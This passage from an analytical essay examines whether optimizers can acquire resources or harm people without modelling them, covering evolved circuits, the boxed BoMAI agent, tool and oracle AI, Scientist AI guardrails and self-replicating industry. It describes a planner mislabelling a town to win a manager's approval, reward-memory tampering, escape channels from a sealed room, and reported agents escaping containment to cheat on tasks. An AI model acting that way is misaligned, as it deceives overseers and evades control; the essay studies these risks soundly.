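Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report a stranger case. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The target frequency, *T*, was 25 kHz. The computer sampled each circuit's output 20 times over two milliseconds. If *a* is the average amplitude, *f* the average frequency, and *L* and *H* the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample, then any circuit with a frequency above 60 Hz scored

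*a* + *k*(*L*/*H*)(*T* − |*T* − *f*|),

where *k* is a constant. The ratio *L*/*H* rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards a frequency close to the target. Layzell included *a* because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. Without some reward for a strong output, even if it was only noise, the search had nothing to build on.

Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and the signals stayed steady long enough to earn a good score. The metal tracks printed on the circuit board served as an aerial.

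Other circuits relied on equipment in the room. Some used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as part of their circuitry and stopped working without it. Some of the successful oscillators ran until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Nobody had specified radio waves or soldering irons as part of the search. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because its programmers would have had to specify in advance which features of the surroundings could affect the circuit. When they simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit, the simulations didn't oscillate.

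So selection on real results can exploit resources that appear in nobody's model, but the measurement limits which ones. A feature of a circuit affects selection only if the search tries it and it changes the score during the test. In Layzell's experiment, the test sampled the output for two milliseconds. The search also needs a route of small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold. A planner can choose fifty steps that are useless on their own because they lead to a power station, but a search like Thompson's would be very unlikely to find all fifty unless most of them raised the score.

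These experiments deprived no one of anything, since the radio waves were a by-product of computers that people were running anyway. The same process could do harm on a larger scale. Suppose the company testing layouts in real valleys happens to try one with a pit that reaches an unmapped aquifer, and the extra water raises output by three crates. The company keeps that layout and tries variations, some of which have deeper pits and produce more. The town's wells run dry, although neither the company nor its software ever represented the aquifer.

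### Models that grow

A planner that learns its model may eventually include things its designers left out. Suppose a chess program has to budget its thinking time, so it learns to predict how long its computer will run each day. A power cut interrupts it on one day in ten. If it has no information about the cause, it can do no better than predict a 10% chance of a cut every day. The average information it fails to predict is then

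−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits a day.

Suppose a larger model includes a variable for the load on the local electricity grid. It predicts every power cut but takes 100 more bits to write down. If the program uses whichever model takes the fewest bits in total, counting both the model and its errors, it will switch to the larger one after about 213 days (100 bits / 0.47 bits per day).

Adding the variable creates an incentive only if the program can also affect the load. If it can only move chess pieces, it will just predict the power cuts better. If it can also schedule other machines on the same grid, it has a reason to shut them down before an important game, even if one of them is a hospital's ventilator. The program can have this incentive without modeling the people who need the power.

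How much of the world a learner's model comes to cover depends partly on which models the learner can consider. A program that can consider only models of chess positions will always treat the power cuts as noise. At the other extreme, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) studies a learner that can consider every computable model of its surroundings. The paper notes that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists even without observing it directly.

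Designers might not be able to see this happen. In a later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the agent's model need not contain anything people would recognize as a state of the world, so searching it for a variable called "electricity" would be of little use.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside

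Cohen and colleagues try to make the outside world useless to the agent, rather than keep it out of the agent's model. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a reinforcement learner, an agent that learns which actions earn a numerical reward. A capable enough reinforcement learner normally has a reason to seize power, because it could then control its own reward and defend that control against people.

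BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies along with rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize the reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it is trying to maximize, so acquiring outside resources such as an extra power station wouldn't increase that reward.

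BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world, but the outside world can't affect its score in time. BoMAI therefore has no incentive to take anything from power stations or people, even if its model includes them in great detail. The chess engine, by contrast, has no incentive to acquire electricity because electricity isn't in its model.

However, BoMAI has to learn that outside events don't matter, and it may not be able to learn this from experience alone. Its rewards are stored in computer memory. It might hypothesize that the reward that counts is the number in memory, rather than the one the operator typed, and that it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the hypothesis that the typed number counts.

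Cohen and colleagues address this through the *prior*, the weight the agent gives each hypothesis before it sees any evidence. They represent each hypothesis as a program with unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ memory cells during an episode. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A hypothesis in which BoMAI can raise its reward by changing the outside world must track that world during the episode, which presumably takes extra cells. If β is 1/2 and the hypothesis needs 20 extra cells, its weight falls by a factor of about a million.

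According to the main safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on models that give it no reason to interfere outside approaches one as β approaches zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward, on average, as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes, and that it consults this mentor less and less often.

These results depend on several assumptions:

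- The true environment and the mentor's true way of acting are among the hypotheses BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that gives BoMAI a reason to interfere outside needs more memory during an episode than the true model does.
- Information can't leave the room while the door is closed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

The assumption about hypotheses makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for the assumption about memory. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This only weakly supports the assumption, which covers every accurate model of a room and the world around it.

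### Doubts about the sealed room

The theorem holds only in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour in any particular episode. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that it gets no reward after the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. But a reader of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a forum post about the result, pointed out that the theorem is consistent with trouble in any finite number of episodes. A single bad episode might be enough to cause serious harm.

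Cohen offered prizes for objections and gave the largest, $120, to Wei Dai for a worry about BoMAI's hypotheses. A short program could predict the operator very well by simulating a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might predict accurately until BoMAI relied on them, then feed it false predictions to make it act in their interests. Cohen put the chance of such hypotheses dominating in that version of BoMAI at perhaps one in five, and accepted that this was very high. The version published the following year instead uses the prior based on memory cells.

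BoMAI also has an incentive to influence the operator while the door is shut. It could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that such a threat isn't very credible, because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could avoid the damage by doing nothing after leaving. Persuasion is harder to dismiss, because an operator might leave the room convinced of a harmful idea and spread it to others, even though BoMAI would gain nothing from its spread.

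In the forum discussion, Cohen answered that effects as surprising as extinction are unlikely unless something is optimizing for them. He also admitted that nobody can rule out side effects from what happens in the room, since those effects are the only reason to run BoMAI. His answer is reasonable as a default, but weaker when an outside effect increases with something the agent does optimize, as the acid does with the crates. BoMAI selects words for their power to persuade one person, and those words may well persuade others.

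The room itself may not be completely isolated. Cohen proposed putting the operator in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a vacuum around each inner box and a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves) around the outside. The operator would type by blocking laser beams, and explosives would destroy everything if the pressure in either vacuum rose. One reader still wouldn't trust it to contain a superintelligence, because there might be channels that nobody has thought of. The evolved radio is an example of an unforeseen channel, since Layzell had not planned for his circuit board to contain an aerial. However, his circuits only received signals, and a Faraday cage would have blocked them.

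BoMAI has no incentive to exploit a leak it hasn't modeled. If it discovers the leak and can use it to raise its reward before the episode ends, the incentive to gain power outside comes back.

The types of system differ mainly in how far their incentives reach, though their effects usually spread further than their incentives do. Real systems may also combine types, for example when developers select a policy based on its results and that policy then plans with a model it has learned.

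| System | Where incentives stop | Where effects stop |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a fixed model | At things the model represents as both changeable and useful | At the physical consequences of its actions, modeled or not |
| Planner with a learned model | At the same boundary, which can move outward as the model grows | At the physical consequences of its actions, modeled or not |
| Learned-model planner rewarded only within a sealed episode | At the walls of the room, if the assumptions hold | Wherever the operator takes its ideas |
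| Policy selected on real outcomes | Selection favours anything that raises the measured score during testing, even if nobody modeled it | At the physical consequences of what the policy does, including after testing ends |

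## Whether a system that only produces outputs can gather resources

BoMAI can act only by printing text for one operator, and many ordinary programs are similarly limited. A proof searcher prints a proof, AlphaFold prints the shape of a protein, and the valley planner can print a layout for a manager to accept or reject. None of them can dig, buy or launch anything. This limit removes one premise of the resource argument, that the system can take what people need, but leaves the others in place. The planner still ranks 120 crates above 108, so its layout still puts pits where the town is.

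How well this protects the town depends on what receives the output. A proof checker reads a proof and answers yes or no. But if the company feeds the planner's layouts straight into the excavators' control software, the excavators dig up the town when the planner prints a layout, even though nobody has changed the planner's code.

### Tools and oracles

The best-known case for building AI this way is *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for assuming that advanced AI would have to be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore.

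In Karnofsky's terms, an agent calculates which action would maximize some quantity and then carries it out. A *tool* does the same calculation but explains the result to its user instead. He thought programmers could nearly always separate calculation from execution, so they could leave out the execution. His tool also treats its data as fixed. If more data would improve the answer, it recommends collecting more and explains why. A planner built like this might recommend buying a second valley, but the manager could refuse.

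In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied *oracles*, AI systems that act only by answering questions, in *Thinking inside the box*. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Karnofsky objected that they had assumed an agent trapped in a box, whereas a tool has no drive that needs containing. Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that even an oracle must be a powerful optimizer, because it has to find good answers among a vast number of bad ones.

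Both can be right, because a system can search very hard for a good answer without searching for ways to influence whoever reads it. Whether it searches for that influence depends partly on what it predicts. A reader's comment on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints the argument, distinguishes predicting what would happen if people carried out a plan from predicting what would happen if the program printed it.

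Suppose the manager is certain to accept the layout that spares the town, which yields 108 crates, but has only a 50% chance of accepting the one that clears it, which yields 120. A planner that scores each layout as if somebody had already built it prints the one that clears the town, whether or not the manager would accept it. A planner that scores the consequences of printing counts no crates from a rejected layout, so clearing the town is worth only 60 crates on average, and it spares the town. But if this planner also writes the summary, and calling the town "disused buildings" raises the chance of acceptance to 95%, clearing the town is worth 114 crates on average. The planner then has a reason to mislead the manager that it wouldn't have if it knew nothing about people.

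An oracle can have a reason to influence people even if its only goal is accuracy. If it predicts that the valley will produce 108 crates next year, a flood could make it wrong, but if it predicts none and the manager closes the valley in response, it will be exactly right. A design called the counterfactual oracle removes this advantage by choosing each answer as if nobody would read it. The designers can achieve this by scoring only answers that a random device has hidden, which can't affect whether the valley keeps running.

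### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a system that gains nothing from any effect its answers have. His 2025 *Introducing LawZero* set out a plan for this non-agentic "Scientist AI", which he founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero to build. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as depending on three things, each a matter of degree: the ability to affect the world, goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

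Two features of the training are meant to achieve this. Contextualization separates facts from statements about them, so a web page claiming that a river is clean counts as evidence that somebody made the claim, which may be false. Consequence invariance means the system gets no feedback during training about what its answers led to. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that companies now train assistants to please people, which makes the assistants care about the consequences of their outputs and can give them goals nobody intended. Under consequence-invariant training, an oracle would gain nothing by getting the valley closed, because the manager's reaction would not affect its score.

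A predictor of this kind would be indifferent to people, since its score depends on the accuracy of its probabilities and not on what happens to anyone. But it would be equally indifferent to crates and power stations, so it would have no use for the town's land. The Scientist AI would still have to know a great deal about people to predict what might harm them.

Bengio's team gives a formal argument for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They would train the predictor to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that each statement is true given the evidence. They argue that it could then predict what agents will do without becoming an agent itself, and that the constraints that keep it accurate also penalize coordinated deception. LawZero notes that the argument rests on assumptions and addresses only the risk of the predictor developing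 hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, occasional honest mistakes, or the safety of agents that people build on the predictor.

Canada and Germany announced up to CAD 300 million for the programme in September 2026, according to LawZero (2026). It has no public product yet, but Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The predictor will first be used as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and independent checks and operational controls surround both the agent and the predictor.

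So people will first use this non-agentic system inside systems that act. How well it protects against harm will depend partly on how people set the threshold for blocking an action. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail blocks an action that has a 3% chance of causing harm but allows ten actions with a 0.5% chance each. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten causes harm is about 5%. LawZero is also researching agentic extensions of the predictor.

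### What a search uses and what people build

A search uses computers and electricity before it produces any output. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search, for example, would have used a great deal of computing even if it had found nothing. As long as people decide how much computing a search gets, it has no incentive to use more, because a candidate proof doesn't score higher for having used more power.

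The program has an incentive to use more computing if it can decide how much to use and predicts that more would help. The operator may not notice that the program can make this decision, since the only visible output is still a proof. Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists many choices that neural networks make while producing an answer, including how much to compute and when to consult an outside source. Each of these is an action, even if the designers think of it as part of the calculation. A program that could rent extra computers during its search could acquire resources as well as print a proof.

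People use resources when they build a system's designs. The valley planner has an incentive to design layouts that take the town's land, because those layouts score higher. If it scores each layout as though it were already built, it has no incentive to get anyone to build one. But the company wants more crates and has the excavators, so it still destroys the town when it builds the layout.

Google Maps can also cause harm without acting. Gwern points out that so many drivers follow such programs that the advice changes the traffic, and sending each driver on their own fastest route can make everyone slower. People in Los Angeles have often blamed route planners for this. The advice can fill a street with diverted cars, but the program gains nothing from it.

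### A plant that leaves its waste untreated

Suppose a company asks an optimizer to design the cheapest plant with a given output. The cost is

*C*(*t*) = 100 + 20*t*,

where *t* is the share of the waste that the plant treats, from 0 to 1. Output doesn't depend on *t*. The optimizer picks *t* = 0, for a cost of 100.

The optimizer has an incentive to skip the treatment, which would add 20 to the cost, but no incentive to poison anyone, since it would choose the same design if the waste were harmless. If the waste does 50 worth of damage to the neighbours, *t* = 0 is much worse overall than full treatment. The optimizer still picks it, whether it knows about the neighbours but gives them no weight or doesn't represent them at all.

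A constraint can prevent most of this harm. If the company requires *t* to be at least 0.9, the optimizer picks exactly 0.9, at a cost of 118. This works even though the optimizer's model leaves out people, because the model includes *t*. But someone has to anticipate the waste and define treatment carefully. If diluting the waste counts as treating it and costs less, the optimizer will dilute it.

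The company could instead add a charge of *p* for releasing all the waste, reduced in proportion to the share it treats. The total becomes

100 + 20*t* + *p*(1 − *t*) = 100 + *p* + (20 − *p*)*t*.

The optimizer treats all the waste if *p* is above 20 and none if *p* is below 20, so a charge of 19 raises the total to 119 without keeping any waste out of the river. The switch is sudden because each additional unit of waste costs the same to treat. If treatment became more expensive as more of the waste was treated, costing 20*t*² instead of 20*t*, a charge of 20 would lead the optimizer to treat half the waste.

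A reviewer can reject the design with *t* = 0 without having written a rule about waste in advance, but only if they see *t* or think to ask about it. If the summary lists only cost and output, a plant that costs 100 looks better than one that costs 120. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, imagines an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and offers two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. Anyone can tell which plan to reject, but a missing filter is harder to notice among thousands of pages of drawings.

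Suppose the plant has 100 waste pipes, five of them have no filter, and the reviewer has time to inspect ten at random. The chance of missing all five is about 58%. If a larger plant has 10,000 pipes, five of them without filters, and the reviewer still inspects ten, the chance of missing all five is about 99.5%. Some dangers also arise only when two parts interact. Ten parts form 45 pairs, but 1,000 parts form 499,500, so reviewing every pair soon becomes impractical.

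The optimizer's search makes this worse, because it offers the reviewer the cheapest designs rather than typical ones. Suppose it considers 1,000 designs, ten of which are dangerous and also cheaper than all the others. It offers them one at a time, cheapest first, until the reviewer accepts one. If the reviewer catches each dangerous design 90% of the time, the chance of catching all ten is only about 35%. The company therefore has about a 65% chance of building a dangerous plant, even though only 1% of the designs were dangerous and the optimizer hid nothing from the reviewer.

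Explanations help only if the reviewer can check them. Replying to Karnofsky in 2012, Yudkowsky pointed out that a full explanation of one move by the chess computer Deep Blue would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool prints a DNA sequence and explains that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Asking for plans that people can understand creates another problem, because the score then depends partly on what the reader thinks. For a system that models the reader, a convincing explanation may be easier to produce than a correct one.

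### Selection by results

People can also build many designs and keep the ones that work best. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that generating and scoring many candidates has improved bounds on old problems in mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, and Zitnik wants AI systems to learn from experimental results as they accumulate.

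Selection on real results can favour harm that nobody measures, much as it favoured stray radio signals in the evolved circuits. Suppose each plant earns 130 a year and has to be rebuilt every year. A plant with no treatment costs 100 and makes a profit of 30, while one with full treatment costs 120 and makes 10. If owners spend all their earnings on plants of the same design, the number of plants grows by 30% a year without treatment and by about 8% with it. If the two designs start in equal numbers, plants without treatment make up about 86% of the total after ten years. The owners' choices are enough to produce this result, even if the program that drew the designs has no incentive to spread them.

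If the company retrains the design program using profit as the training signal, the program might learn what raises profit, including which summaries the manager tends to approve, and start choosing its outputs for their effects on people. Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this. A predictor trained to be consequence-invariant could presumably still use a test result as evidence about a drug, as long as it earned no reward for having proposed the test.

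### Why people let tools act

Karnofsky expected tools to be the default, because practically all software he knew of could run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without a user's approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the software that makes suggestions because it is the part they interact with.

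Gwern argues that people want to reach their destination and have little interest in the directions themselves. The pressure to remove the human also grows as the AI improves. Suppose designing a plant takes an hour and reviewing the design takes another. If AI cuts the design time to 36 seconds, the whole job is only about twice as fast. Removing the review as well makes it 200 times as fast as it was originally. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, the human players once contributed a good deal by choosing among the program's suggested moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, even mistakes as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

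Gwern adds that agents will be better at finding answers, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can always limit itself to answering when acting wouldn't help, so in principle it needn't do worse than a tool. This is a good reason to expect agents to outperform tools on hard problems, but it doesn't make every tool worth replacing. Once a proof searcher has produced a valid proof, there may be nothing left for an agent to do. He also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents.

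Karnofsky had anticipated part of this argument. If people seeking power race to build agents, he wrote, they are unlikely to slow down for anyone's theory of safe agents, so the right response is security measures that stop them from launching unsafe ones. He may well be right, but then the safety of tools depends on people continuing to use them as tools.

For a few years, chatbots seemed to support Karnofsky's view, because they could discuss almost anything but mostly just answered questions. By 2026, developers were giving the same kinds of model the ability to act. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes the growing use of language models as autonomous agents that review literature, run experiments and write complete papers. That September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed recent incidents in which agents had escaped their containment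 to cheat on tasks and had coordinated towards goals nobody specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

Karnofsky was right that a very general AI could work as a tool, and that programmers can separate calculating from executing. But this separation also makes it easy to add execution later, and so far people have behaved much as Yudkowsky and Gwern expected. The same pressure to add execution applies to a narrow planner that knows nothing about people and could never persuade anyone to give it excavators. If the manager's review delays digging by a month, the company loses about ten crates, nearly as many as it would lose by sparing the town.

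## How much an optimizer must know about society to gather resources at scale

Once somebody gives the valley planner a bank account and a fleet of excavators, it can gather resources in two ways. It can go through the economy by buying things, signing contracts, persuading people and complying with the law, for which it needs some model of people, or at least of prices as a proxy for them. It can also bypass the economy and use its machines to dig, refine and build what it needs without anyone's agreement. For that it needs a great deal of knowledge of physics and engineering, and machinery that can make more machinery.

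### Buying without knowing about sellers

A program can buy steel even if its world model doesn't include sellers. The model might contain an order form that lowers the account balance by $800 and brings a tonne of steel a week later. The price reflects the steelworkers' wages, the cost of coal and how badly other customers want the steel, so the program doesn't have to represent any of these.

An order form can keep a program from taking other people's land even if the program has no concept of property. The town's ten plots aren't for sale, so they don't appear on the form, and a planner that can acquire land only by ordering it can't take them. If the planner also controls excavators, though, it can send them onto plots it hasn't bought.

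Buying at the listed price can still be deadly. Suppose a region harvests 100 tonnes of grain, and the residents who don't farm can pay at most $300 a tonne. A program that turns grain into fuel worth $400 a tonne would gain by buying the whole harvest at $301. The farmers do well, nobody breaks a law, and everyone who relied on buying grain goes hungry. (The government might ban the sales, in which case the program would register only that its orders had stopped arriving.)

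An optimizer can buy a few tonnes of steel with an order form and a card payment, but building a steel mill requires planning permission, a loan, insurance and several hundred employees. The bank will ask who owns the company, and the neighbours will object to the noise. An optimizer with no model of people can't answer either of them. A company's staff would probably negotiate on its behalf, so it could still acquire a lot, but only while people kept working for it.

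Knowing a lot about people doesn't guarantee success in business. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, likens Claude's attempts at running a small shop to a child's lemonade stand.

### Whether trade would protect people

An optimizer that gets resources through the economy has some reason to keep its trading partners alive. The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall thought this reason would last. His argument in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

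In Hall's example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make one of either. Over an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, which you buy from him for 12 widgets. You finish with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make by yourself. Joe finishes with 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours. Hall concludes that AIs and people will still gain from trading, no matter how productive the AIs become.

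Hall also expected an AI to benefit from being honest. An AI with no natural lifespan would have to hide a theft forever, and in an earlier lecture, *Ethics for Machines*, he adds that discovery becomes more likely as the number of intelligent minds nearby grows. Mark Waser went further in 2008, arguing, in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's summary, that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals.

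Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agents in their model do trade, but only as long as trading yields more than taking. They accept Waser's argument for a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A machine more powerful than that may gain far more from some other action, such as covering the land with laboratories, than from any bargain.

By Hall's numbers, without Joe you would spend two hours making eight doohickeys and the other six making 48 widgets. Trading with him gives you 52 widgets, so he is worth four widgets a day to you. But if you are a program that can copy itself, a second copy working at Joe's bench would make 64 widgets a day. Replacing him therefore leaves you better off unless it uses up more than 60 widgets a day.

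Yudkowsky makes the same point about land. Comparative advantage didn't ensure that Europeans would gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their territory, since people's labour isn't necessarily worth more than the land they live on.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee anyone a living. You would never give Joe more than 16 widgets for his eight doohickeys, because you could make the doohickeys yourself in the time it takes you to make 16 widgets. If Joe needs 20 widgets a day to survive, he starves, even though every trade with you leaves him better off.

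Hall himself warned that AIs might differ in ability much more than people do, and that an early lead in acquiring resources could remove the pressure to cooperate. He also wrote that any two agents with different goals will each do better by controlling a resource themselves, which is very close to the argument he was trying to answer. His case for honesty seems strongest in a world with many agents of similar strength, where others could punish a thief.

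### Ants and the missing language

In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that people are wrong about why they don't trade with ants, a comparison often used to dismiss the possibility of trade with AI. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, and nobody can force them to do it.

She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, and guesses that $5 might be enough to hire them. A colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. The trade doesn't happen because people can't tell ants what they want or what they would pay. Even a simple message like "leave the house and we won't kill you" would help both sides.

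Grace thinks the comparison of people facing AI to ants facing people fails on the most important point, because AI can communicate with people. She concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. But a creature with no useful skills can still offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the effort of killing it.

This reply works well for an AI that knows about people but gives them no weight, unless people's land is worth more to it than anything they could offer. The reply fails completely for an optimizer that doesn't know people exist, because it can't negotiate with them. Such an optimizer is even less able to negotiate with people than people are with ants, since people at least know that ants exist.

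Residents could still keep an ignorant planner off the town's plots, either through sabotage or by helping it. If they repaired the excavators only while the town was standing, a planner that learns from experience might find that machines last longer when those plots are intact. But it would have to learn this before it cleared the plots.

### What going around the economy requires

Machinery that operated independently of the economy would have to mine its own ore, collect its own energy and build more of itself. If it relied on outsiders for even a small share of its parts, the amount they had to supply would grow with the machinery. A 100-tonne factory that doubled every year would reach about 13 billion tonnes after 27 years. If it could make only 95% of its own parts by weight, outsiders would have to supply five tonnes of parts in the first year and about 340 million tonnes in the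 twenty-seventh.

| Scale | Through the economy | Around the economy | Where ignorance of people would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | An account, listed prices and a delivery address | A digging machine, a power source and spare parts | The owner closes the account or switches off the machine |
| A region's mines and factories | Contracts, permits, loans and staff | Working methods for hundreds of industries, and machines that make nearly every part | Courts, police and suppliers cut off its land, power or parts |
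| A planet | The agreement of many governments, or enough influence to do without it | Machines that make all their own parts, including chips, and can replace losses anywhere | Armed resistance, unless the machinery grows faster than people can destroy it |

Laws and property claims stop a system only when people enforce them. If the planner digs on somebody else's land, a police officer can stop the excavator by taking its ignition key. A system ignorant of people can't predict this, so it would probably lose its first machines very early, when it has only a few.

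Ignorance of society might matter much less at the largest scale. If the optimizer's machinery doubles every year, people have to destroy half of it every year to keep it at the same size. That would be easy if there were ten factories in known places, but perhaps impossible if there were ten million. The optimizer could replace wrecked factories the same way it replaces rusted ones, without knowing that anyone was attacking it.

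### Organisms that changed the air

Living cells already extend themselves in this way, and they changed the Earth's atmosphere without having a model of anything. The air had almost no oxygen for roughly the planet's first two billion years. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, dates the Great Oxidation Event to about 2.45 billion years ago, when oxygen rose from a few parts per million at most to probably about 1% of the atmosphere.

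Oxygen accumulated in the atmosphere because the ancestors of today's cyanobacteria evolved a kind of photosynthesis that uses sunlight to split water and releases oxygen as waste. At first the oxygen reacted with other substances at the Earth's surface before it could build up, and for a long time the extra life may mainly have raised the level of methane. But the methane helped hydrogen escape into space, and less and less oxygen-consuming material came up from the Earth's interior. Once oxygen passed a threshold of a few parts per million, it rose quickly and permanently.

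The oxygen reacted with methane and other greenhouse gases that had kept the planet warm, and Watson connects this with glaciations in which ice came close to the equator. Free oxygen was also poisonous to much of the life that existed then. The cyanobacteria gained nothing from either effect. They split water to get something else they needed, and the oxygen was a byproduct, like the acid from the valley's pits.

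The dates are uncertain. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event and terminated the Lomagundi excursion* puts the onset at 2.32 to 2.22 billion years ago and cites evidence that this kind of photosynthesis began up to 600 million years earlier. Watson puts the delay at about half a billion years.

As cyanobacteria show, an entity can transform the surface of a planet without knowing about its victims or anything else. But they are a poor guide to how an AI might do it. Their oxygen took hundreds of millions of years to build up, whereas machinery that doubled every year could grow from a single factory to billions of tonnes in under three decades. People might also notice such machinery and try to destroy it. Cyanobacteria faced no such opposition, only chemical reactions that used up some of the oxygen.

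The more important difference is that the cells could already copy themselves, whereas an excavator can't build another excavator. The cells made every part of a new cell from water, dissolved chemicals and gases, and the new photosynthesis only had to improve machinery that had evolved over a very long time. Watson also points out that this kind of photosynthesis evolved only once, and suggests it may have been so unlikely that most planets with bacteria never go through anything similar. The Great Oxidation shows that such a change is possible, but not that it is likely.

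### Self-extending industry in 2026

Engineers would have to build an industry that can reproduce itself, as cells already do. Binder estimates how fast such an industry could grow, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In his model, he replaces all human labour with robots and computers, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow at most if it reinvested everything it made. With 2017 production methods, it would double about once a year.

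Robots and computers turn out to be a small part of what the system has to build. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. Other inputs matter more:

- Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and Binder expects a switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power to stretch the doubling time towards two years.
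- *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, from his longer series, identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.
- *The AI industrial explosion part 3* allows the production methods to change and shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise conclude that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research.

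Binder replaces the workers in his model, so an optimizer could use his tables to plan the growth of an entire industrial economy without representing any people, though he doesn't discuss this implication. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* described the result as building automated factories on an alien planet inhabited by some unimportant "native critters". If the critters occupy something useful, the builder can pay them, trick them, push them out or kill them, and output grows in every case. The builder needs a model of the critters to pay or trick them, but not to bulldoze their burrows.

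The tables fall far short of a working plan, though. They record how many dollars' worth of aluminium an aircraft factory buys, but not how to smelt aluminium or rivet a wing. A system would have to learn that from somewhere else, and if it learned from human manuals, it would also learn something about people.

Binder's results also depend on AI that can do any work people can do, and in August 2026 he wrote that current systems were not close to this. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who shared it on a forum thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence about how likely it was.

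Robot production today is far from a self-extending industry. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were for research and marketing because few could do useful work. Factories also produced about 570,000 robotic arms, a much more mature product whose output doubles only about every eight years.

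These robots rely on the rest of the economy for parts such as reducers, the sets of gears that let a fast, weak motor move a heavy limb. The basic humanoid in the report needs six reducers of one type, of which the world makes about three million a year, and four of another, of which it makes about two million. Even if all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

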